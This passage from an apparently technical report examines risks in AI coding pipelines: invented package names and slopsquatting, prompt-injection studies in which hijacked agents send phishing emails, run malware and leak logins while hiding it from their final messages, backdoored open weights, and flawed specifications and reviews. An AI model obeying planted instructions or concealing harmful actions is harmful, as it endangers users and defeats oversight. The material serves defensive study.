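| DeepSeek V3.2 | downloadable | 5.51% | 2.93% | 4.80% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | closed | 5.95% | 2.67% | 5.02% |

The open model no longer stands out, and Haiku, the smaller of the two Claude models, invented fewer names than Sonnet. The rates are not fully comparable with those from 2024, because Churilov took names from install commands and import statements without asking the models to list packages. The rates also depend on how names are counted. Earlier versions of his study counted some correct module names as invented packages, and fixing this and other errors lowered each model's rate by about a fifth.

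DeepSeek V3.2 has several hundred billion parameters, so its result doesn't apply to a model on a laptop. Churilov excluded small and quantized local models and warns that they may still invent package names at rates like those of 2024. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) supports that warning. The eight models it tested, including two with 1.3 and 1.5 billion parameters, invented an average of 24.7 percent of their Python package names. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model invented nearly half of its names (48,330 of 100,896).

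In the same study, a retrieval layer reduced the average to 11.5 percent. When Spracklen and colleagues added descriptions of real packages to the prompt, Code Llama's rate fell from 26.28 to 13.40 percent, but DeepSeek's fell less, from 16.14 to 12.24 percent.

### From an invented name to an attack

Attackers query models as the researchers did, asking many programming questions and collecting the package names that don't exist. They then publish malware under some of those names. Later a model suggests one of them to a developer, whose computer downloads the attacker's package. This attack is called slopsquatting. Nesbitt (2025) recalls in *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* that the name came from a conversation he had with Seth Larson in April 2025.

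The attack depends on models repeating their mistakes. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 requests that had led to an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back in all ten runs for 43 percent of the requests, and in none of them for 39 percent. An attacker can therefore register the names that recur.

Churilov estimates that a search as large as his would cost about $1,160 in model fees. Registering a package is free, and neither registry reviews a first upload. He found 104 package names that all five models invented, so a single package with one of these names could reach users of several companies' models. However, the registries' rules block some of the names.

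Few people seem to have exploited these invented package names so far. Of the 2,282 names in Churilov's study, someone registered 25 within about six months. At least one of those packages contained malware. Churilov didn't inspect most of the others, and some may belong to researchers or defenders. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had belonged to malicious packages before the registries removed them.

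A coding agent that is allowed to run install commands makes the attack easier, because a package can run code during installation and malware could therefore act before the reviewer receives the diff. Installing packages in a temporary environment without passwords or publishing keys limits the damage, much as it did for planted text in the previous section.

Looking up each package name before installation catches packages that don't exist, but not those an attacker has already registered. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) counts a package as invented if it doesn't exist or was first registered after the model's knowledge cutoff. A harness could hold packages registered after the cutoff for a person to check, but this would also stop some genuine new packages and would miss malware registered before the cutoff.

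### Insecure code and code that doesn't work

A coder that uses only real packages can still write a login form that an attacker can bypass. The evidence that small models write vulnerable code more often is weak. In the poisoning study by Lin and colleagues, the smallest model, Llama-3-8B, had the lowest rate of vulnerable code when the retrieval store was clean, though the measurement was rough.

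Those researchers also didn't run the programs, and a program can avoid vulnerabilities by doing very little. A useful test has to check both function and security on the same program. Suppose two coders each write 100 programs. 80 of the first coder's programs work, but 20 of those are insecure. 40 of the second coder's programs work, and 5 of those are insecure. The second coder has fewer insecure programs among those that work, but only 35 that are both working and secure, compared with 60 from the first.

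The retrained DeepSeek model shows this trade-off. Its package names became much safer, but its success on programming exercises fell by half. A team that measured only the package names would have considered the retrained model an improvement.

### How readily open models obey planted instructions

A small coder may also be more likely to follow instructions that an attacker hides in a file. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested this with compliance documents. Planted instructions succeeded 83.8 to 89.7 percent of the time on three open models with seven or eight billion parameters, compared with 55.8 percent on GPT-4o and 10.7 percent on Claude Sonnet 5. The models also differ in age and training, so size alone may not explain the gap. GPT-4o's high rate suggests that a commercial model from a large company is not necessarily safe.

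In September 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, made a larger comparison of three DeepSeek models and four US models. It gave some of them agent tasks in a simulated environment that contained hostile instructions. Agents running on R1-0528, which CAISI considered DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents running on US frontier models. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

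A ratio like this doesn't give the absolute risk. A twelvefold difference could mean 12 percent against 1 percent or 60 percent against 5 percent, and CAISI's announcement gives neither rate. The announcement also quotes the US commerce secretary as saying that "American AI dominates", so readers have some reason to look for political framing.

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford, who makes uncensored open models, objects that outsiders cannot reproduce CAISI's private benchmarks and that CAISI should have tested other open models, such as Llama and Mistral. The first objection is sound. The second is only partly right. One of the four US models CAISI tested, OpenAI's gpt-oss, also has downloadable weights, but one model is too few to tell whether DeepSeek was unusual among open models.

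Hartford expects that testing more of them would show a problem with open models in general, which he says have fewer safety layers than proprietary ones. A later result counts at least partly against that explanation. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), none of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. Before measuring, CAISI had used separate practice cases to choose the best attack for each model and situation. It then used an automated system to develop new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than other open-weight models but fewer than the closed US models.

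The second test covered only one malicious task, in an office environment with emails and documents, so it may not predict what happens in a code repository. The comparison also favours the closed, hosted models, because CAISI tested them with their providers' extra safeguards switched on but ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers. Someone who runs a model at home has to supply any such safeguards themselves.

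*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that included coding agents. In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models in 41 scenarios, 15 of which involved code repositories. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and keep its final message from revealing it. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a capable closed model.

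These rates don't measure the chance that a real attack succeeds. The attackers could see the conversation and knew which action they had to cause, but many were beginners, and they chose which models to attack. The ranking still shows that neither ability nor closed weights guarantee resistance. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that attacks that beat the most resistant models often worked on less resistant ones, while the reverse was less common. An attack developed for a frontier planner may therefore also work on the local coder.

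### What can be wrong with the weights

Anyone can train an open model further and upload the result under a similar name. That training could add a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. For example, the model might write normal login code unless the prompt contains a certain company's name. A benchmark that never includes the name would not reveal the backdoor.

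Hartford points out that CAISI's report contained no evidence of backdoors in DeepSeek's models. He suggests that readers run the weights locally and monitor the network, and says they will see no data leaving the machine. This test can show whether the program running the model sends data out, but not whether the model writes insecure code in response to a trigger.

Some older model file formats can run code when a program loads them, while safetensors, the format Hartford describes, stores only the model's numbers. A developer can also compare a file's checksum, a short code calculated from its contents, with the one the publisher gives. A match means that nobody has changed the file since the publisher calculated the checksum, but it doesn't show how the publisher trained the model.

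Compressing a model changes its weights, so published scores for the full model may not apply to the compressed file. Raschka recommends a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters that takes up about 22 gigabytes. At 16 bits per parameter it would need 70 gigabytes, so the usual download has only about five bits per parameter.

CAISI ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2, with eight bits per weight, and reproduced the developer's scores on a science and a mathematics benchmark. This check can expose a badly damaged model, but a model could keep its mathematics score and still become worse at recalling package names. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) found that a small 4-bit model invented more than half of the github.com addresses it gave for Go packages. To measure how much compression contributed to such errors, a team has to run the same requests through the original and compressed versions.

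Raschka notes that updating to a newer model can break an existing workflow even if the new model solves more tasks. He tries new models on a personal set of five tool-use tasks. The Qwen model passed three and a small Gemma model passed none. A team could run a similar set after every change to the model, its compression or the harness, and add requests that test whether the coder invents packages or follows planted commands. It would need far more than five tasks to detect a small loss of security, though five are enough to reject a very poor model.

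### What stays on the machine

This testing is more meaningful for a model run locally, because the model file stays the same until someone replaces it. A hosted model can change without notice. Churilov requested DeepSeek V3.2 through the company's servers, but responses from the same period were labeled with the name of a newer model, V4 Flash, so he can't be certain which one he measured.

A developer can also inspect more of a local system. Raschka had another coding agent audit the source code of Qwen Code, an open-source harness, before he installed it. The audit found that the harness could send session identifiers and information about tool use to Alibaba even when the model ran locally. Other coding harnesses have similar defaults. Raschka turned off both the reporting and automatic updates, so he must install security fixes himself.

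The larger leak in a divided pipeline comes from its design. Suppose a company uses a local coder to protect its pricing formula. The hosted planner reads the formula to plan a change, so the planner's provider has it before the local coder starts writing. After the local coder edits the file, the hosted reviewer receives a diff with the old and new versions.

Some material stays private, such as failed attempts, test output and files that neither hosted model opens, and this can be most of the text in a long coding session. But the important parts tend to be needed for planning and review. PlanTwin's abstract descriptions would hide the raw files from the planner, but a hosted reviewer would still have to be given the code. A company that can't let the formula leave its machines has to run the reviewer there too, and accept any problems a local model misses.

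Even a package lookup sends out some information. Nesbitt and Larson discussed how a registry's records of failed requests reveal the names that people try to install. If one of those names belongs to a company's internal package, an outsider who learns it can register the same name publicly, and a badly configured installer may fetch the outsider's version.

### What a reviewer can find in the diff

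Several of these faults leave no trace in the finished code, so even an excellent reviewer would miss them.

| Fault | Visible in the diff | Tool or record needed |
|---|---|---|
| Invented package | The name | Registry lookup |
| Malware under a registered name | The name, but not the malware | Package scanner, plus the package's age and publisher |
| Insecure function | The code | Security scanner and tests that attack the program |
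| Hijacked coder that sends files away | Usually nothing | Log of commands and network traffic |
| Altered model file | At most the code it wrote | Checksum from the publisher |
| Worse behaviour after compression or an update | At most the code it wrote | The same tests on the old and new versions |

A reviewer's judgement is best used on insecure functions. A security scanner looks for known patterns, such as user input that goes straight into a database command. It may miss code that lets anyone approve a refund when only managers should be able to. A reviewer can notice the missing check if that rule is in the specification or obvious from the rest of the code.

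Reviewers are less useful for checking package names. Spracklen and colleagues asked models whether names were valid Python packages, and GPT-4 Turbo scored about 90 percent on both precision and recall. Suppose a reviewer catches 90 percent of invented names and wrongly flags 10 percent of real ones. Among 1,000 names, 50 of them invented, it would catch 45 invented names and wrongly flag 95 real ones. A registry lookup would find all 50, as long as nobody had already registered any of them.

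## When the reviewer checks code against a specification it wrote

An online shop wants to accept returns within 30 days of delivery. The planner mistakenly writes "accept a return within 30 days of the order" into the specification, and the coder follows that sentence. A model derives the tests from the same sentence, so they check that the software accepts a return 30 days after the order and refuses one after 31 days. Both tests pass. The reviewer finds that the code matches the specification and approves the change.

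A customer then orders a coat on day 0, receives it on day 12 and sends it back on day 35. That is 23 days after delivery, so the shop should accept the return, but the software refuses it. The correct deadline for this order is day 42, so the software wrongly refuses every return from day 31 to day 42.

The code conforms to the specification, and only the planner made a mistake. No later stage could find it, because the code, the expected test results and the reviewer's standard all came from the same wrong sentence. *A Design Theory for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes a related failure, in which field names and date formats came to differ between two sides of a system while the tests on each side kept passing. It calls them "two proxies of one truth, each checked only against itself".

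### How many faults get through

A short calculation shows how much a reviewer like this can achieve. Let $s$ be the share of tasks with a wrong specification and $q$ the share of those that someone catches. Among tasks with a right specification, let $c$ be the share in which the code departs from it and $d$ the share of those departures that tests or review catch. The share of all tasks that end in faulty software nobody has caught is then

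$$E = s(1-q) + (1-s)\,c\,(1-d).$$

The first term counts wrong specifications that get through, and the second counts code errors that get through although the specification was right.

Suppose a pipeline handles 1,000 tasks, with invented rates of $s$ = 6 percent, $c$ = 10 percent and $d$ = 80 percent. Nobody checks the specifications, so $q$ is 0 and all 60 wrong ones get through. In the other 940 tasks, the coder departs from the specification 94 times and the checks catch about 75 of those, which leaves 19. In total, about 79 tasks, or 7.9 percent, end in faulty software.

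| Checks | Wrong specifications caught ($q$) | Code departures caught ($d$) | Faulty results that escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0% | 80% | 7.9% |
| Perfect conformance checking | 0% | 100% | 6.0% |
| Half of wrong specifications caught | 50% | 80% | 4.9% |
| Both improvements | 50% | 100% | 3.0% |

Perfect conformance checking would remove only the 19 code errors and leave the 60 wrong specifications. Conformance checking is still worth improving because, at these rates, raising $d$ by ten points removes about nine faults, while raising $q$ by ten points removes six.

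The formula simplifies by assuming that every caught fault leads to a correct repair and that a wrong specification always produces wrong software. A coder that has also read the request may occasionally get the rule right despite the wrong specification. The formula also leaves out false rejections.

### Giving the reviewer the original request

The reviewer could read the shop's request as well as the specification. If the request contains the words "of delivery", the two texts contradict each other, and a careful reviewer can catch the mistake. This uses a few more tokens and raises $q$ above zero.

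Checking the code against the original request doesn't help if the request only mentions "30-day returns". The owner may mean 30 days from delivery, but neither the request nor the specification includes that detail. Even if the request is clear, the reviewer may misread it the same way the planner did, especially if one model does both jobs. A model that assumes return periods start with the order could do so both when writing the specification and when reviewing the code.

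A specification may also narrow what the reviewer looks for. *SGCR* (2025), a code review framework, was designed around the concern that a model given explicit specifications will treat them as a checklist. In one part of the framework, a model therefore looks for problems without the specifications first, and other models then check the suspected problems against the relevant rules. The concern is plausible, but the effect was not measured.

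Traycer, a commercial tool that plans and reviews work for other companies' coding agents, is built around this kind of review. Its makers describe a version in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes the plan, the user's own agents write the code, and GPT-5.1 reviews the diff "against the phase's plan and acceptance criteria". The reviewer also looks for side effects outside the plan, using the same search agents as the planner.

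Traycer has some protection against a wrong plan. Before planning, it asks the user about design decisions missing from the request, and the user can step in at any stage. Asking "30 days from what?" would have saved the shop's returns rule. But the planner has to notice that the question is open, and a planner that has already assumed the order date has no reason to ask. The makers' description doesn't mention whether the reviewer also gets the user's original words, and it gives no rates of missed faults or false alarms. (A later section covers whether a different model makes a better reviewer.)

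The parts of a plan that a reviewer needs most are often the least complete. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) checked the work three coding agents did before coding against a validated list of points they should have covered. The table gives the average share of planning points covered across six models.

| Agent | Where to make the change | How to make it | Constraints and validation |
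|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 79.7% | 64.5% | 41.6% |
| Codex | 65.6% | 49.0% | 37.1% |
| OpenCode | 43.8% | 31.1% | 24.8% |

If a plan leaves out a constraint, a reviewer that works from the plan cannot check the code for that constraint. Codex covered only 41.9 percent of the points about what the data means, such as which of two dates a rule should use.

### When the reviewer refuses correct code

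A reviewer can misjudge whether code meets a specification even when the specification is correct. In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, Jin and Chen (2025) report an earlier version of their code-judging test from the first section. This version used three models and only correct programs. The models had to give a yes-or-no answer alone, with an explanation, or with an explanation and a fix.

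Models often rejected correct code, so Jin and Chen tried two other prompts. One has the model list what the requirement demands and then check the code against each item. The other has it describe the required behaviour and what the code does, then compare the two descriptions. The table gives the share of correct programs that each model accepted on HumanEval.

| Model | Yes or no | With explanation | With explanation and fix | List of demands | Two descriptions |
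|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.4% | 22.0% | 11.0% | 72.0% | 85.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 59.1% | 56.7% | 53.0% | 67.7% | 73.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.0% | 69.5% | 67.0% | 82.9% | 78.0% |

The new prompts didn't help everywhere. On MBPP, the list of demands lowered GPT-4o's acceptance of correct code from 63.7 to 48.3 percent. Jin and Chen also overstate the list's benefit for GPT-4o on HumanEval. They report a gain of 61 percentage points, but the rise from 52.4 to 72.0 percent is about 20 points. The gain is 61 points only compared with the prompt that asked for a fix.

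A larger problem is that every program in the study was correct, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100 percent. The new prompts may have made the models more accurate or merely more lenient.

The 2026 version of the test also included buggy programs, so it shows how a stricter prompt affects both the buggy programs a model accepts and the correct ones it rejects. On MBPP, asking GPT-4o for an explanation and a fix reduced the number of buggy programs it accepted from 19 to almost none, but raised the number of correct programs it rejected from 184 to 451. The effect differed for other models. On HumanEval, Mistral Small rejected fewer correct programs when it had to explain its verdict, but accepted about twice as many buggy ones.

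These rates can differ between studies of the same model. With a yes-or-no prompt, GPT-4o accepted 52 percent of the correct HumanEval programs in the first study and 74 percent in the second.

False rejections matter even when the reviewer rarely misses a bug. Suppose a coder gets 90 of 100 programs right, and the reviewer has GPT-4o's better rates from the second study, accepting 2.4 percent of wrong programs and rejecting 26.2 percent of correct ones. It will reject about 10 wrong programs and 24 correct ones, so about seven in ten rejections will be mistakes that can send working code back for repair.

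A reviewer can also be right to reject a program but wrong about the bug. When GPT-4o correctly rejected buggy HumanEval programs, its explanation matched the symptom in 98.2 percent of cases but the type of bug in only 59.1 percent. These figures are approximate because GPT-4o also judged the matches. A coding model that is given the wrong type of bug may repair the wrong thing.

Jin and Chen propose a filter that checks each rejection by running code. When the model rejects a program and offers a fix, the harness runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the requirement. If the original passes and the fix either behaves the same or fails, the harness overturns the rejection. Across the five models, the average false rejection rate fell from 54.8 to 16.3 percent on HumanEval and from 69.0 to 28.9 percent on MBPP. The false acceptance rate rose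 by at most 2.5 percentage points.

The benchmark's tests were a trustworthy oracle. With tests derived from a faulty specification, the same filter can do harm. Suppose the shop's reviewer notices the mistake, rejects the code and offers a version that counts from delivery. The original passes all the tests. If one test includes a late delivery, the corrected version fails it, and the filter restores the approval. If no test includes a late delivery, the two versions behave the same, and the filter again restores the approval. (A later section covers what happens when agents have only the tests they write themselves.)

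### Asking the person who knows

In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) argues that only the user can determine whether a specification is correct. Since users have limited time, he suggests keeping interactions with them brief and using stand-ins for their intent, such as tests.

For the shop, one example is enough to expose the mistake: "A customer orders on 1 March, receives the coat on 13 March and returns it on 5 April. Should the shop accept it?" The owner answers yes, but the answer under the specification is no. The owner doesn't have to read the code or the specification.

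An example is useful only if the planner's reading and another plausible reading give different answers. If the coat arrives on the day of the order, both rules give the same answer, so the owner's confirmation doesn't show which rule they meant. A planner that has produced only one reading may have trouble finding a useful example.

Showing people the rule itself works less well, at least when the rule is code. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 86 Python programmers saw small functions with model-written assertions, lines of code that state what must be true of a function's result. They recognized 73.9 percent of the correct assertions as correct but only 49.0 percent of the incorrect ones as incorrect, and they were about equally confident in both cases.

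One function returned the items that two lists share, without duplicates. For the lists `[1, 1, 2]` and `[1, 4]`, the correct result is `[1]`, but the faulty assertion required `[1, 1]`. Of the programmers who saw the faulty assertion, 10 percent recognized that it was wrong, while 92 percent of those who saw the correct assertion judged it correctly.

Plain-English explanations gave no overall benefit. When an explanation left out part of what the assertion required, programmers were less accurate than with an exact explanation and more confident than with no explanation. Their experience also made no detectable difference. The functions were small, and the assertions came from older models. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones wouldn't necessarily be easier to spot.

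A shop owner may do better than these programmers, because the owner knows the shop's policy, while the programmers were judging someone else's function. The researchers also watched ten more programmers think aloud. In 18 of the 29 cases where participants decided an assertion was wrong, they had used an example that made it fail, though usually to confirm a suspicion they already had. A harness could supply such examples even when the person suspects nothing.

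A planner can also ask about gaps before it writes the specification. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 tasks based on real software jobs from Upwork, a freelancing site, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The coding agent received an incomplete request and could question a model that played the client and had the full requirements. Another model checked the client's replies before the agent saw them.

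The researchers then made two copies of the agent's context. In one, the agent built the software without further help. In the other, it answered questions about what the client wanted. Keeping these runs apart prevented the questions from giving the builder hints.

Of the nine models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best. It scored 87.5 percent on the questions, and its software passed every acceptance test in 67 of the 100 tasks. The other models passed between 39 and 63 tasks. Even GPT-6 Astra misunderstood or only partly understood some requirements after asking as many questions as it wanted. Models that understood more also built more working software, but this doesn't show how much asking questions helped, since a more capable model is likely to be better at both.

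The simulated client was more helpful than many real ones because it had complete requirements from the start. A shop owner may not think about late deliveries until a customer complains. When the first request in an original Upwork conversation left out requirements, an average of 69.2 percent of them came up in the first quarter of the conversation. The rest came later, so a single round of questions at the start could miss them. Astra also helped extract the requirements behind the benchmark's questions, which may have given it a slight advantage.

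### Why a proof doesn't settle it

A team can write the specification in a formal language, which has exact rules of meaning. A program called a verifier can then try to prove that the code meets the specification for every possible input. For the shop, the planner's rule would be

$$\text{accept} \iff t_{\text{return}} - t_{\text{order}} \le 30,$$

where the times are in days. A proof covers every combination of dates, including late deliveries, which is far more than any set of tests can do. But it proves that the software follows this rule, and the shop wanted a rule with $t_{\text{delivery}}$ in place of $t_{\text{order}}$. In the escape formula, a proof can raise $d$ to 100 percent for the properties in the specification, but $q$ stays where it was.

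*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives a neater example. Suppose the requirement is to sort a list, but the formal specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. The paper's test set includes 182 cases written in Dafny (a language with a built-in verifier) where the formal specification doesn't match the requirement. The code passes verification in all of them.

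Writing the specification formally still helps, because the formula has to name a date and can't leave "30 days" vague. A person can then examine that choice, or a question can be generated about it. But if a model makes the choice without pointing it out, the formula merely looks more authoritative than the sentence it replaced.

Models also make many mistakes in formal languages. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) tested 30 models on TLA+, a language for describing distributed systems. At best, 26.6 percent of the specifications were well formed and 8.6 percent had the right meaning. For PDDL, a language for planning problems, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that more than 96 percent of outputs were well formed but only 24.8 to 34.2 percent had the right meaning. Checking the form is easy to automate but gives little assurance about the meaning.

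The same survey points out that checking the meaning is circular for a new kind of task. An automatic check needs another formal description known to be correct, and if the team had one, it could have used that as the specification. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) notes that a sentence may not correspond to any single formal statement, because ordinary language is ambiguous. If the shop's owner has never thought about late deliveries, "30-day returns" doesn't yet have a complete meaning to translate.

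### A second, independent specification

Writing the specification more than once and comparing the versions partly avoids this circularity. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) has a model translate the same requirement into logic several times. A solver, a program that decides whether logical statements can be true together, then checks whether each version implies the others. Persistent disagreement suggests that the requirement is ambiguous.

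In the shop's case, one version might count from the order and another from delivery. The solver could find dates on which they disagree, such as an order on day 0, a delivery on day 12 and a return on day 35, which would be a good example for the harness to show the owner. But if every version counts from the order, their agreement proves little, because the same model wrote them all and may have made the same assumption each time.

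The solver can also check for rules that contradict each other, can never apply or are redundant. In a published specification for a dialysis machine, it flagged 2 of 64 requirements as redundant. The shop's wrong rule would pass these checks, since it is consistent with the other rules and applies to real orders.

Claimcheck, a tool by Amster and colleagues, instead splits this work between two models. One translates the formal specification back into plain English, and the other compares the translation with the original requirement. The translating model doesn't see the requirement, because a model that has just read "sort a list" may expect to find a sorting rule and overlook what is missing.

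They tested the tool on 3,234 pairs of a requirement and a formal text in four languages. A third of the pairs contained harmless rewrites, so a model couldn't do well just by noticing edits. The table gives the average of two rates, the share of faithful texts accepted and the share of unfaithful ones rejected.

| Method | Dafny | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model sees both texts | 84.0% | 79.7% | 81.5% | 79.6% |
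| The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and common errors | 88.9% | 83.2% | 85.3% | 83.0% |
| Blind translation, then comparison | 93.1% | 87.9% | 91.3% | 88.0% |

About half of the gain comes from the blind translation, and the rest comes from the list in the prompt. Letting the translator see the requirement lowered the results by 0.8 to 3.0 points, so knowing the expected answer slightly affected how the model read the specification. In a version where the comparing model also saw the formal text, the benefit shrank as that model got stronger and disappeared for the strongest one tested. A frontier reviewer may therefore gain little from the extra step.

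On Dafny, the tool missed 5.5 percent of the wrong specifications and rejected 8.3 percent of the right ones. If those rates held in the invented pipeline of 1,000 tasks, the tool would catch about 57 of the 60 wrong specifications, and escaping faults would fall from 7.9 to about 2.2 percent. The tool would also raise about 78 false alarms, more than half of all its warnings, and someone would have to sort through them.

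A real pipeline would probably do worse, because the Dafny programs were textbook exercises with planted errors, and each had a written requirement to compare with. If the shop's request had mentioned only "30-day returns", the translation "within 30 days of the order" would have looked like a match.

Running independently written code can also expose a bad specification or test. *E2E-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build software from scratch, checked each draft task by having coding agents attempt it. When a test failed, a reviewing model decided whether the code had broken a stated requirement or the test had rejected code that met it. This could reveal defects that were hard to find by reading alone. A pipeline could likewise have a second coder work from the shop's original request. If that coder counted from delivery, its code would fail a test with a late delivery, and someone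 would have to ask which rule was right.

*A Design Theory for AI-Assisted Software Development* suggests a check that takes less work, which is to change the specification on purpose. The harness might change 30 days to 31, have the model rewrite only the test, and run the new test on the old code. The test should fail. If it passes, it doesn't depend on the number. This can catch a test that no longer reflects the specification, but it wouldn't help the shop, because the test would fail as expected even though both versions counted from the wrong date.

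### Finding and repairing a faulty specification

Models can also look for errors by reading generated specifications directly. *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (Gathani, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies this for questions such as "What would customer churn be if complaints were reduced by 50%?" Three models turned 405 questions into 1,215 specifications, which another program used to build interactive charts. People compared each specification with a human-written account of the question's meaning.

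The models got 52.4 percent of the specifications right. Of the 578 wrong ones, only 58 failed to run. The other 520 could produce a chart that looked plausible but answered a different question. Like the returns rule, these specifications were clear and usable but wrong. One set a score to 0.5 when the question asked for an increase of 0.5. Another included every type of email when the question asked about one type.

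Models then judged whether each specification contained an error, and they were right 64 percent of the time. People had found errors in about 44 percent of the specifications, so a program that never reported an error would have been right 56 percent of the time. The models flagged too many specifications, about 64 percent. (Gathani and colleagues give exactly 64.06 percent for both the accuracy and the share flagged, so one of the figures may be a misprint.) The models were even worse at naming the type of error.

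Repair worked better after a person had identified the error. The model then received a description of that type of error with corrected examples, and the share of correct specifications rose to 80.4 percent. In a shop, the owner or a developer would point out that the rule uses the wrong date, and the model would rewrite it. But some repairs damaged neighbouring parts of the specification. In one case, a model asked to repair a filter replaced it with a different restriction, which changed what the chart compared.

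Letting a model diagnose faults in a specification adds to this risk. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) found that repairs based on a model's diagnosis missed real faults and made some correct specifications wrong. Using fixed checks on each specification's form and behaviour instead cut the rate of such damage to 1.3 percent, nearly a tenth of the rate with model diagnosis. However, these checks cannot reveal that the shop meant the delivery date.

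## Do different models make the same mistakes?

Several checks in the previous section use a second model to write another specification or program for comparison. They expose a mistake only if the second model doesn't make it too. Engineers faced the same problem decades ago with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. The programs then run in parallel, and the system uses the majority answer. With three versions, a fault in one does no harm as long as the other two handle that input correctly.

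Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates N-version programming to 1978. Writing N versions of a program costs about N times as much as writing one, so the method mostly interested people working on safety-critical systems. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and people are trying the method again.

### What shared mistakes cost

As with Cursor's stacked reviews, a second reviewer helps only if it misses different faults. Two reviewers that each miss 10 percent of faulty programs jointly miss 1 percent if their misses are independent, and up to 10 percent if they are not. For two reviewers with the same miss rate $m$, the general rule is

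$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + \rho\, m(1-m),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when they are identical. At a correlation of 0.5, 5.5 percent of faulty programs get past both reviewers, more than five times the rate for independent misses.

Shared mistakes also make majority voting less effective. If three versions each fail on 10 percent of inputs, a majority fails on 2.8 percent of inputs when the failures are independent and on 10 percent when they are identical.

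Two reviewers' mistakes can be correlated simply because some programs are harder to judge than others. Suppose each reviewer misses 20 percent of the faults in the harder half of the programs and none in the other half, so each misses 10 percent overall. If neither influences the other, they both miss the same 4 percent of faults in the harder half, or 2 percent of the total. That is twice the 1 percent expected if every program were equally hard.

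### Knight and Leveson's test

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether programs that people develop independently also fail independently. They collected 27 versions of one program. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) describe this design in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* and repeated it with AI agents.

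The programmers were students at two universities who worked without communicating. Their program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor, based on 15 conditions, many of them geometric. Each version had to pass 200 test cases before the researchers ran it on a million random inputs and compared its answers with those of a reference program.

The versions failed together so often that Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independent failures at the 99 percent confidence level. They limited this conclusion to "the particular problem that was programmed" (quoted by Ganssle, who edits a newsletter on embedded systems). A later analysis found that a few types of fault, mostly in the geometry, caused most of the shared failures.

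Some proponents of N-version programming attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, argued more broadly in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs.

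### The same experiment with coding agents

Ron and colleagues gave the original specification to 69 combinations of harness, model and programming language. The five harnesses included Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, the 23 models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and the languages were Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 tests and were then tested on the million inputs.

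To calculate how many shared failures to expect, the researchers used each version's own failure rate. If failures are independent, the chance that an input defeats at least two versions is

$$P_{\ge 2} = 1 - P_0 - P_1,$$

where $P_0$ is the chance that it defeats none and $P_1$ the chance that it defeats exactly one. Over a million inputs, this predicts about 115 shared failures. The researchers counted 429.

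The ratio of 3.7 understates how strongly failures coincided among most of the versions. One bad version failed on 10,469 inputs, and its overlaps with the others make up about 85 of the 115 shared failures expected by chance. Among versions written in the same language, the observed count was 17 to 155 times the expected count.

Most of the shared failures came from one geometry problem. Two of the conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle may contain them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, while the smallest circle that contains them has a radius of 5. If the maximum radius is 6, the points fit, but a program with this fault can wrongly reject them.

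The mistake appeared in all three languages and with several agents. When two versions came from different agents and both failed somewhere, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 87 of 158 pairs (55%). For two versions from the same agent, the figure was 34 of 52 (65%), so changing the agent helped a little.

The 200 initial tests were unlikely to catch such a fault, because a version that fails on about 420 of a million inputs has about a 92 percent chance of passing 200 random tests.

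Ron and colleagues then simulated a majority vote for every possible group of three versions. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

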